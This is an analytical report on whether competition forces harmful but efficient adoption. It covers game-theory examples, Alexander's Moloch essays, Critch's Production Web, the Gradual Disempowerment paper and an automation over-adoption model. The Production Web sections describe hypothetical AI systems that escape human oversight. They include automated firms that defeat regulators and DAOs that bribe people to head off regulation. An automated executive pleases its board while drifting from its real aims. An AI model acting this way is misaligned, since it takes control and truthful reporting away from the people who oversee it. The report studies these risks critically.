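# Does competition force firms and governments to adopt efficient but harmful changes? The claim and the frictions that may prevent it

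## What does it mean for competition to force a harmful change?

Economists, political writers and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that competition leaves firms and governments little choice about adopting new methods. In their view, once a cheaper way of working exists, those who decline it lose customers, investment or power to those who adopt it, so everyone adopts it, even when this leaves everyone worse off. This argument rests on what this report calls the "efficiency assumption", the belief that actors quickly adopt whatever lowers their costs because rivals displace those who do not. Many AI scenarios depend on this assumption, since they describe companies handing first their work and then their management to software because competitors have done so.

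A harmful efficient change benefits each actor who adopts it but harms others, or harms the adopters as a group. "Efficient" has two meanings, and the harm can fall on different groups.

### Efficient for whom?

A change is efficient for a firm when it lets the firm produce the same thing at a lower cost to itself. Efficiency for society counts everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a dye works saves 100 a day by releasing its waste water untreated, and a town downstream then spends 150 a day on cleaning its supply. The firm is more efficient, but society loses 50 a day. If the town spent only 60, society would gain 40 a day, though the town would still be paying for the firm's saving. In both cases the change is efficient for the firm and harmful to the town, so a change can be efficient but harmful whether or not society would be better off without it.

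The town's bill is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. CORE Econ, a free online economics textbook, gives the example of antibiotics. A patient takes them for a minor illness, or stops the course early to save money, and feels better, and the supplier makes a sale. When resistant bacteria spread to other people, the harm doesn't fall on the patient or the supplier, so neither takes it into account.

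A change can also harm those who adopt it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by defecting (taking the option that serves itself at the others' expense) whatever the others do, yet all do worse if all defect than if none do. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* illustrates this with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who choose between a chemical pesticide and a method that relies on beneficial insects. If one sprays, the chemical drifts across and kills the other's insects. If both spray, all the pests die, but the water becomes so contaminated that the farmers need a costly filtration system. In the version on 1cademy, a site with study material for the textbook, each farmer earns 3 if neither sprays and 2 if both do, while a lone sprayer earns 4 and his neighbour 1. A farmer always earns 1 more by spraying, so both spray and each earns 2 instead of 3.

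Self-interest does not always lead to a harmful outcome. 1cademy's *Pest Control Game as a Contrast to the Invisible Hand Game* contrasts the pest control game with one in which two self-interested players both gain, as when each farmer grows the crop that suits his land and they trade. The players are self-interested in both games, so the outcomes differ because of the payoffs.

A change that leaves its adopters worse off can still benefit society. Two petrol stations that have secretly agreed to keep prices high are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other but both earn less once both have cut. Motorists gain from the lower prices, and competition law exists partly to break up such agreements. Anyone who claims that competition makes "everyone" worse off therefore has to count the effects on customers, workers and neighbours as well as on the firms.

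A dilemma explains why managers choose a change, but market selection can spread the change even when some managers refuse. In market selection, less profitable firms shrink or close and more profitable ones grow. If one of two bakeries on a street finds a cheaper way to make the same bread, it can lower its prices and draw customers from the other until the other closes. This process is slow, though. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats bankruptcy as a reliable outer test that constrains the faster and sometimes mistaken planning inside firms. Because the efficiency assumption includes the word "quickly", it cannot rest on bankruptcies alone and also requires managers who see the threat coming and act before their firms fail.

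Friction counteracts competitive pressure by slowing, blocking or raising the cost of a change that would otherwise benefit whoever makes it. For example, a household might miss out on a cheaper electricity supplier because it never gets round to filling in the forms.

### Two firms and a friction

Two competing firms can each adopt a new method or hold back. The table gives their earnings, with firm A's first.

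| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A adopts | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B does not adopt, A earns 12 by adopting and 10 by not adopting. If B adopts, A earns 8 by adopting and 6 by not adopting. A gains 2 by adopting in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore adopt and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had adopted. These are the farmers' payoffs doubled, with 4 added, so the structure is identical. A model of over-automation applies similar reasoning to many firms that are replacing workers.

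Adoption may also carry an extra cost, such as the expense of fitting the method into existing operations. If that cost is 1, a firm still earns 1 more by adopting than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt, and each earns 7, less than the 8 they earned without this friction. If the cost is 3, a firm that adopts alone earns 9 instead of the 10 it would earn by holding back, and a firm that follows its rival earns 5 instead of 6, so neither adopts and each keeps 10.

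A firm gains 2 by adopting, before paying the cost of adoption, so firms stop adopting once that cost exceeds 2. As the cost rises towards 2, each firm's earnings fall from 8 towards 6. Just above 2, firms no longer adopt and each earns 10. More friction therefore helps the firms only if it is enough to stop them from adopting, and otherwise lowers their earnings.

Some real frictions behave differently from this simple cost. A tax of 1 on adoption also fails to deter firms, but the government receives the money, so society doesn't lose it. An obstacle that only delays adoption can be worth having. If the figures are yearly earnings, a five-year delay that doesn't raise the eventual cost lets each firm earn 10 a year instead of 8 during those five years. A friction that affects only one firm can leave that firm worse off than no friction would. If only A faces the cost of 3, B adopts and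 earns 12, while A holds back and earns 6 instead of 8. This gives firms under a strict rule good reason to want their rivals under it too.

### What has to be true

The firms in the table know their payoffs, choose at the same time and face no consequences beyond those shown. In real cases, the efficiency assumption requires four premises to all be true. The division into four premises is original to this reference.

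1. The change lowers the adopter's full cost. Integration cost, what a firm spends to make a new technology work in its own operations beyond the purchase price, can break this premise. A clinic may buy cheap scheduling software and then spend more on moving records and retraining staff than the software saves.
2. Actors can see this and act quickly. A manager who cannot tell whether a vendor's figures apply to her own business will wait for someone else to try first. A public agency with a two-year purchasing procedure will be late even if its officials are certain.
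3. Those who hold back must follow or fail. Customers with long contracts, or with a habit of going to the same shop, give a firm with higher costs time and perhaps a permanent living.
4. The harm does not return to the adopter through customers, workers or law. A boycott, a strike or a court judgment can turn an externality back into the adopter's own expense. A fine of 3 would do the same work in the table as an adoption cost of 3, provided that the firms expected it before they chose.

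The premises fail in different ways. If the full cost is too high, the change was never efficient for the firm, and adoption stops until the cost falls. Poor information and slow procedures mostly produce an adoption lag, the time between a technology's availability and its use by a given firm, industry or country. Loyal customers allow firms with old and new methods to coexist. Backlash is resistance by customers, workers or voters that raises the cost of a change after an actor has announced or made it, and it may reverse a decision that looked profitable when it was made. A scenario may therefore misjudge the speed of adoption and still predict the eventual outcome correctly, but it may get that outcome wrong if it overlooks harm that comes back to the actor.

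The scheme applies less well to governments. A ministry with high costs does not go bankrupt, so the pressure to follow rivals or fail has to come from voters, businesses that can move abroad, or foreign powers.

### Alexander's Moloch, and the room for slack

Writers on AI still use the form of the argument that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The name comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for a civilisation that destroys people. Alexander uses it for a system that everyone inside dislikes but no one can leave on their own. He calls the mechanism a "multipolar trap". When a competition rewards one thing, and competitors can get more of it by giving up something else of value, those who do so prosper and the rest copy them or die out. The survivors end up in roughly the same positions relative to each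 other as before, but without the thing they gave up.

His cases include a garment maker who cannot raise wages without losing to cheaper rivals, countries that arm because their neighbours do, and jurisdictions that cut taxes and rules to attract business. In the starkest case, some rats on an island give up making art to spend more time finding food, and once the island is full, no artistic rats remain.

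Alexander presents the rats as a theoretical limit and gives four reasons why the world does not look like their island. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough for wasteful habits to survive. Physical limits keep some kinds of exploitation from giving an advantage. Firms and politicians have to satisfy customers, workers and voters to win. People also coordinate through laws, customs and institutions that can punish defectors.

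Alexander uses the example of a coffee plantation to explain how he thinks the third of these can fail. If the plantation lets quality slip too far, buyers will leave, and if it cuts wages too much, pickers will leave. But if it finds a pesticide that raises yields and secretly sickens its customers, or a robot that picks more cheaply than people, its profit no longer depends on the welfare of the customers or the pickers. The premise about returning harm is then true, and Alexander expects technology to make it true more often.

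The essay shows, with many plausible cases, how competition can force a harmful change, but not how often competition is intense enough to do so. In a reply, the blog Nintil objects that the argument appears to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and holds that if people were 95 per cent selfish rather than 100, niceness would have a chance of winning. In the two-firm example, that much concern for others would not be enough. An owner who valued her rival's earnings at 5 per cent of her own would count the 4 that her adoption costs the rival as 0.2, against her gain of 2. She would need to value them at more than half of her own to decide against adopting. A little goodwill could do more where it sustains a custom of shunning defectors, because a defector then loses business.

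In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander applies the idea to a fully automated market. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the executive with business software. Each replacement is good for profit. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Output keeps growing, but it no longer serves the human purposes the company started with.

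The harm here builds up over many decisions, each sensible on its own terms, rather than at a single moment when two firms play a prisoner's dilemma. Alexander is unsure that the story holds together. Companies exist to sell to people, or to sell to companies that do, and he suspects that ownership must also lead back to people. Humans might vanish from such an economy only by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of companies each served the next slightly wrongly. He calls the essay speculative and says that he does not expect the future to look like this. The term remained in use, though, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which introduced the Production Web scenario, credits him with it.

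His third essay, *Studies On Slack* (2020), is about what weak competition makes possible. Alexander imagines animals for which an eye needs three parts. Each part requires 1 per cent more food, and none is useful without the other two. Under perfect competition, an animal with one part always loses to an eyeless one, so eyes never appear. With some slack, his word for relief from competition, a few animals with only some of the parts survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the rest. With no competition at all, eyes might appear but would not spread. He interprets the Japanese car industry the same way, though he invites correction on the history. High Japanese tariffs gave Toyota time to develop better methods, and American tariffs were low enough for those methods to reach the United States and force its carmakers to adapt.

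No competitor can give itself slack for long, but a larger group can sometimes provide it. Alexander suggests that competition among universities could lead them to offer tenure, which frees researchers from having to publish every year. A reader commenting on the essay disputes this history, arguing that tenure owed more to nineteenth-century teachers organising for it than to universities discovering that it worked. If so, people inside a competition can win some relief by pressing for rules, without waiting for selection among institutions to produce them. Another commenter points out that slack by itself gives no direction, and that most of what a protected company might try will be useless.

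Slack makes refusing a change less damaging to a firm, whereas friction makes adopting it more expensive. In the two-firm example, a firm that refuses while its rival adopts earns 6. If it needs 5 to stay open, an owner who dislikes the new method can keep refusing for as long as she is willing to accept the lower income. If it needs 7, she has to adopt or close.

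## Which scenarios about AI depend on this claim?

Two accounts of how people could lose control of an economy run by AI depend heavily on the efficiency assumption. The AI researcher Andrew Critch presented the first, the Production Web, as a set of short stories in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The second, *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is a longer argument. In both, firms and governments adopt software one decision at a time because it benefits them, and those decisions together cause the harm, so neither account requires AI systems to conspire against people.

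### The Production Web

In the first version, 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that assists managers. The software studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff and even settle some staff conflicts. The tools then "sweep through companies in nearly every industry" and replace managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that do not automate their decisions "begin to fall behind", which pushes them to automate too.

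The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the others, and they come to trade largely among themselves. Together they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can operate without anything from outside. This closed network is the production web. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers.

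The companies switch from banks to digital currencies because human-run payments are too slow. Regulators then have no paper trail to audit. They also struggle to show harm, because competition law judges companies by their effect on consumers, who are receiving plenty of cheap goods. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down. Production then exhausts or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until no humans are left.

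Critch's scenario relies on the efficiency assumption mainly in two sentences. The sentence about software sweeping through industries contains the first two premises, on cost and on quick action. The sentence about falling behind contains the third, but Critch does not say how far behind such a company falls or how long it could survive. The scenario relies on the assumption again when the companies abandon the banks, because no supplier, landlord or tax office insists on being paid in ordinary money. Critch gives more support for the fourth premise, that the harm does not come back to the adopter. Cheap goods keep customers content, the missing records and the consumer standard make the law ineffective, and the companies have no workers left to strike.

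Critch wrote further versions to show that the details matter little. In 1b the software writes code, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In 1c the banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance, which extends the third premise from firms to governments. Some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but no government can do so without fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

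Critch calls what these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process among many participants that tends towards the same result whichever of them carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Versions of the Production Web differ in the order in which jobs disappear, what happens to the banks and how governments respond, but in all of them the pressure to produce is the same and humans lose all control. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, which keeps correcting a system towards one state, because it favours faster ways of producing and eliminates slower ones. He concludes that fixing or closing a single company would not be enough, and that people would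 also have to reduce the pressure.

The versions vary who acts but hold the strength of competition constant, so they illustrate the efficiency assumption without testing it. In a version where installing the software cost more than it saved, no web would form. Critch himself mentions policy research which found that industries have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards, and which predicts that competition will work differently across industries.

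In a much faster version, 1d, adoption depends less on the fear of falling behind and more on attractive offers. The offers come from decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and earn money for themselves. By day 150 they have profitable arrangements with almost every major company. They avoid a backlash by building free houses and giving homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

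### Who receives the proceeds?

In the comments under Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the extent to which AI systems do what the people they work for want), accepted that competition leads firms to produce and reinvest efficiently. He objected that this doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. A company whose software served its shareholders would also automate fully and would trade just as profitably with other automated companies. It would then pay its shareholders, who could buy food and clean water. If people end up with nothing, the software must have stopped serving its owners, which Christiano would call a failure of alignment.

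Critch replied with the example of an automated chief executive that begins by meeting its board regularly, so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer, even after it warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards kept their meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The boards are in the same position as the two firms in the earlier table, and they give up supervision.

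Christiano thought a system that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He also thought looking after people would cost a rich automated economy very little. Using a calculation about savings rates, he argued that owners who paid this cost would fall behind extremely slowly. Critch agreed that the cost would be small in the long run but expected the early advantage of ignoring human values to matter more. In his view, companies can easily agree on a simple aim such as raising production, but would struggle to bargain over a complex one such as protecting human values. Christiano asked why rival companies would cooperate even on production, since a firm would lose by giving its best methods to a competitor.

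So the two disagree mainly about how much keeping software under its owners' control hurts competitiveness, and neither had measured this. Another commenter argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, since they already regulate companies over much smaller dangers and honest AI advisers would warn them of a catastrophe. In Critch's personal judgement, there was still at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he judged that there was a further 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control to advanced AI and go extinct as a result.

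Owning shares may also protect people less than Christiano's argument suggests. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. A person with shares in two rivals can lose when one destroys the other. Shareholders would need a way to tell their companies to stop, which small shareholders rarely have.

This ownership objection applies to a claim that Critch needs in addition to the four premises, that people cannot direct what an automated economy produces. It does not apply to the spread of automation, since Christiano also expects companies to automate fully.

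### Gradual disempowerment in the economy

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why today's economy serves people reasonably well. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. People spend their wages on what they want, so producers have to supply those things. If AI takes over the work, people lose their wages and their wishes have less influence on what the economy produces.

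They give four reasons why firms would make this switch. Firms that keep strict human oversight would make slower and worse decisions than their rivals, and might eventually be unable to compete. Software is easy to copy, never tires and doesn't need years of training. The authors wrote in January 2025 that employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while AI systems faced few comparable costs. Once people expect a task to be automated, they stop training for it, which makes automation more necessary.

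"Gradual Disempowerment" states the efficiency assumption in its summary: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." This claim is weaker than Critch's because "eventually" allows for decades of delay. The paper's reasons about copying and regulation support the first premise, but they don't include a firm's integration costs. For the third premise, the paper cites books on business and AI but gives no figures for how quickly cautious firms lose their customers.

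They describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer through investments or a basic income but lose influence over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. A later paper by other researchers, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), condenses this argument into a flowchart in which AI capability leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. The first step, from capability to use, takes the efficiency assumption for granted.

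### Gradual disempowerment in the state

The chapter on states makes a similar argument. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration, and this gives citizens influence even where elections are weak. The chapter gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could ignore its citizens more safely than any earlier government, and could stop protests before they grew.

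Three incentives would lead governments to replace people with AI. A country that relied on people for defence and economic planning might lose power to one that relied on AI. Automated administration would be faster and, in the long run, cheaper, though it may cost a lot to set up. Rulers would also gain officials who don't take bribes or build a following of their own. Only the first incentive depends on competition between states. The other two would tempt a government that had no rivals, so this part of the argument could hold even if competitive pressure turned out to be weak.

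Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that when states compete, whatever is effective "becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The third premise therefore has more support here than in the economic chapter.

### What could slow the process

The authors consider laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation, and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and countries that hold back may become weaker than those that don't. The authors therefore rely on the efficiency assumption a second time, to explain why friction would not last.

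They also explain why one part of society could not easily rescue another. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on a state that has less need of them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that restrains it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it, and these conflicts can slow or redirect a technology. In an image he borrows from the historian Alex Roland, a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He also quotes a model of runaway AI progress that, by its authors' own account, "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions", apart from limits on resources.

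The criticism is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice the process and stop it, but it exposes a problem of timing. Strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work, and boycotts once consumers have little money. Voters lose some of their influence when the state no longer needs their taxes. These losses come late in the process. In the early years, when firms are still deciding whether to automate, workers, customers and voters have most of their present power, so the fourth premise is weakest when the process has to start. The best answer Kulveit and colleagues give is that companies already lobby against AI regulation. Jedlička calls his own historical analogies mainly heuristic, so they are evidence that resistance sometimes redirects a technology, but not of how often it does.

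### Would the owners let it happen?

Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, extends the ownership objection to this scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People who lose their wages can still own shares and land, and AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Competition also doesn't require AI to own anything, because an owner can leave all the decisions to unsupervised software and keep the profit. Davidson accepts that wealth could become extremely concentrated, but some people would still hold it.

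He also thinks the remaining owners and leaders would probably coordinate. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders would have truthful AI advisers, and they would face the same dilemma repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible. He guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

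Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so the ownership argument ends up relying on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. A co-author responded that a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but in a world without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension.

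Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership means control, and gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has little say over it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that owners would lose that power without noticing.

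Another reply in defense of the argument relies on competition again. Safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI, and competition would then stop people from using a solution to alignment even if they had one. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards, and each such deal would put pressure on other leaders.

Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and AI that doesn't seek power but serves its users imperfectly. Coordination could fail in this world because one country's AI would have to inspect how another country's AI was trained before it could trust a promise from it, and the second country would refuse for fear of leaking secrets. He found this version more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely.

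Both accounts argue hardest for the fourth premise and say least about whether adopters benefit on net and how quickly adoption happens. The table separates what each argument needs from what its authors try to establish.

| Premise | Production Web (1a to 1c) | *Gradual Disempowerment*, economy | *Gradual Disempowerment*, states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change lowers the adopter's full cost | Needs it in nearly every industry; Critch assumes it | Needs it; the authors argue from copying and lighter regulation, without integration costs | Needs it in the long run; the authors concede high initial costs |
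| Actors can see this and act quickly | Needs it for the story's pace of a few years; Critch assumes it | Needs adoption to outpace regulators, but sets no date; the authors give little argument | Needs it only where early adopters gain a lasting lead; the authors cite work on military and economic rivalry |
| Those who hold back must follow or fail | Needs it for firms, and in 1c for countries; Critch asserts it | Needs it; the authors give reasons but no rates | Needs it for rivalry between states, less for savings and control; the authors cite research |
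| The harm does not return to the adopter | Needs it; Critch argues from cheap goods, missing records and dependence | Needs it from the start; the authors argue mainly for the later stages | Needs it from the start; the authors argue from taxes, automated policing and weaker protest |

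## When is automation profitable for each firm and harmful to all?

Critch and Kulveit et al. both describe firms that automate because their rivals do, but neither calculates how much automation would be too much, or for whom. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026, revised June) calculates both with a small mathematical model in which workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with software keeps the whole saving on wages, but the worker's lost spending reduces the sales of every firm in the market. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose if they decided together.

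### How the model works

The model describes an industry of identical firms. Each starts with the same number of tasks, employs one worker per task, and decides what share of the tasks to hand over to AI. The paper's example values are illustrations, not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s | Saving per automated task, w − c | 0.7 |
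| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on this industry's product | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ | Spending the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |
| N | Number of competing firms | 7 |
| k | How steeply the integration cost rises | 1 |

A displaced worker in the example loses a wage of 1 and recovers 0.3, which leaves her 0.7 short. She would have spent half of that on the industry's product, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales.

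Firms automate their easiest tasks first. Integrating one more task costs k times the share already automated. If k = 1, the first task costs almost nothing to integrate, the task at the halfway point costs 0.5, and the last costs 1.

All the firms produce the same amount and sell it at the same price, so they divide the industry's revenue equally. When one firm automates a task, the industry's revenue falls by 0.35, and that firm bears a seventh of the loss, 0.05. It also saves 0.7, so it is 0.65 better off before paying for integration. It keeps automating until the next task would cost 0.65 to integrate, which happens at 65 per cent of its tasks. In symbols, each firm automates the share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks.

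If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 0.35. Automating each task would then gain them only 0.35 before integration costs, and they would stop at 35 per cent of tasks, or (s − ℓ)/k. If either formula gives a result below 0, firms automate nothing, and if the result is above 1, they automate everything. The over-automation gap is the difference between the share of tasks that competing firms automate and the share that would maximise their joint profit. In this example it is 30 percentage points.

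A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, because their automation lowers its revenue by the same amount whether or not it automates too. It would automate 65 per cent of its tasks even if it knew the other six firms would hold back.

Both owners and workers lose from the gap. A firm's profit per original task is 0.016 higher than if nobody had automated, but it could have been 0.061 higher. Workers' income falls from 1 to about 0.55, but it could have been about 0.76. Firms are still slightly better off than before AI, so in this example automation harms them only compared with what they could have achieved by acting together.

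A monopolist would have no gap, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. Two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent, and a very large number of firms would each automate 70 per cent. Going from one firm to two therefore creates half of the largest possible gap.

This basic version doesn't rely on the premise that firms must follow or fail. A firm that refuses to automate gives up the saving but keeps its share of sales, so no firm automates for fear of losing customers to a cheaper rival. The fourth premise, that the harm does not return to the adopter, holds only in part, because a seventh of the lost revenue returns. NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, a news report on the paper, describes an arms race in which a firm that slows down becomes less competitive. That description fits an extension of the model in which AI also raises output per task, so a firm that automates more than its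 rivals wins sales from them. When all firms try this, the gains cancel out, but each has automated even more of its work.

### How friction changes the gap

In the earlier two-firm example, an extra cost either stopped adoption completely or didn't stop it at all. Here firms can automate some tasks and not others, and the effect of a higher integration cost is less regular. The last two columns show the results when firms compete, per task a firm started with.

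| k | Share automated by competing firms | Share that maximises joint profit | Gap in percentage points | Profit compared with no automation | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0 | +0.200 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 30 | +0.100 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 100% | 54% | 46 | +0.025 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 30 | +0.016 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 17.5% | 15 | +0.008 | 0.77 |

Raising k from 1 to 2 halves the gap. Lowering k to 0.3 removes it, because integration is then so cheap that even firms acting together would automate everything. The gap is widest at k = 0.65, where competing firms only just reach full automation.

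Friction also blocks automation that would benefit all the firms. As friction (k) rises from 0.3 to 2, the share of tasks automated that maximises joint profit falls from 100 to 17.5 per cent, and each firm's gain almost disappears. Workers' income rises as automation falls, because in the example they lose more income from every automated task than they recover.

Workers can therefore be harmed even when there is no gap. At k = 0.3 they have lost 70 per cent of their income, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating this case as harmless. They also calculate the best share for a planner who cares about workers' income as well as profit. If the planner valued a dollar of workers' income at only a quarter of a dollar of profit, that share would be about 58 per cent at k = 0.3.

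### When firms face a true prisoner's dilemma

The model becomes a prisoner's dilemma when integration costs nothing (k = 0), the saving per task is smaller than the industry's loss (s < ℓ), and there are more than ℓ/s firms. Without an integration cost, automating any task brings the same gain, so a firm automates either all of its tasks or none.

The example values don't meet the second condition, since the saving of 0.7 is twice the loss of 0.35. If AI cost 0.8 per task instead of 0.3, the saving would fall to 0.2 and the threshold would be 0.35/0.2, or 1.75, so two firms would be enough. With seven firms, a single firm's profit per task changes as follows, compared with a market in which nobody automates.

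| | The other six hold back | The other six automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 0 | −0.30 |
| The firm automates | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The firm gains 0.15 by automating in either case, yet all seven end up 0.15 worse off than if none had.

With these spending habits, the dilemma arises only if AI costs more than 65 per cent of the wage. If AI is cheaper than that and integration is free, owners as a group gain from full automation, and the remaining harm falls on workers. Many AI scenarios assume software far cheaper than people. In those scenarios, firms in the model would have little reason to regret automating, and the main problem would be that workers lose their wages while owners keep the savings.

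### Why a tax changes the outcome and a basic income doesn't

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals. In the example with k = 1, this is six sevenths of 0.35, or 0.30. The tax reduces a firm's gain per task from 0.65 to 0.35, so the firm automates only 35 per cent of its tasks, the share the seven firms would choose together. If the government returns the money to the firms in equal sums, regardless of how much each automates, each firm gets the full cooperative gain of 0.061. Friction could also bring the share down to 35 per cent, but k would have to rise to about 1.86. Each firm would then gain only about 0.009, because it would spend the rest on integration.

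In the model, a universal basic income is a payment that everyone receives, employed or not. It raises the industry's sales by the same amount whether or not a given firm automates. The firm still saves 0.7 per task and bears only 0.05 of the lost sales, so it still automates 65 per cent however large the payment is. The payment protects living standards, but it could also widen the gap by attracting new firms to the industry, since each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales.

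A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. It takes the same fraction of every gain and loss, so the most profitable share of automation stays the same. Retraining works better. If displaced workers recovered 65 per cent of their lost wages instead of 30, competing firms would automate slightly more than before, 67.5 per cent, but the share that maximises joint profit would rise to 52.5 per cent. The gap between the two shares would fall from 30 to 15 percentage points.

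An agreement among some of the firms would also only partly help. If four of the seven acted together, they would automate 50 per cent of their tasks, while the other three would stay at 65 per cent. Each member would be tempted to break the agreement, and firms can't easily see how much their rivals automate.

A tax authority would face the same measurement problem, though the authors think it could use payroll and purchasing records. They also accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. If even cooperating firms would automate everything, there is no gap for the tax to correct. For an economy in which AI has replaced most human labour, they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits, although neither instrument corrects the gap during the transition.

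### How much depends on the assumptions?

The gap exists only if displaced workers don't recover all of their lost income. If they recovered 80 per cent of it, the gap would shrink from 30 points to fewer than 9. If they moved into better-paid work, it would reverse, and firms would automate too little. The paper supports its assumption that workers don't fully recover by citing research from 1993, which found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. It leaves open how quickly people who lose work to AI will find new jobs, and allows that the effect may be too small to detect if they find them fast enough.

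The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rich owners already have all the everyday goods they want, so they save any extra income or spend it on luxuries. If owners instead spent half of their profits in the industry, competing firms in the example would automate about 61 per cent rather than 65, and most of the gap would remain.

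The workers' own spending matters more. In the example, workers spend half their income on their own industry's product, which happens in few industries. If the share were 2 per cent, the gap would be just over one percentage point. Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) describes the lost demand as spread across the whole economy. A high share is more plausible on that reading, but the "industry" must then include most businesses that sell to consumers. The paper that gives the example argues in reply that a model of one industry understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others.

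The basic version also keeps wages fixed. If wages fell from 1 to 0.6, competing firms would automate only 27 per cent of their tasks, and the gap would narrow to 18 points. But even workers who kept their jobs would lose two fifths of their pay.

Published criticism seems scarce. In *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, the blogger aiwithmike objects to the assumptions of a single closed industry, identical firms and owners who spend nothing. He also objects to treating AI's abilities and the cost of integrating it as known and unchanging, since real deployments are uncertain. This second objection concerns the premise that actors can see their gains and act on them, because a firm that doesn't know its own k can't calculate its most profitable share.

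### Who benefits from the lower price?

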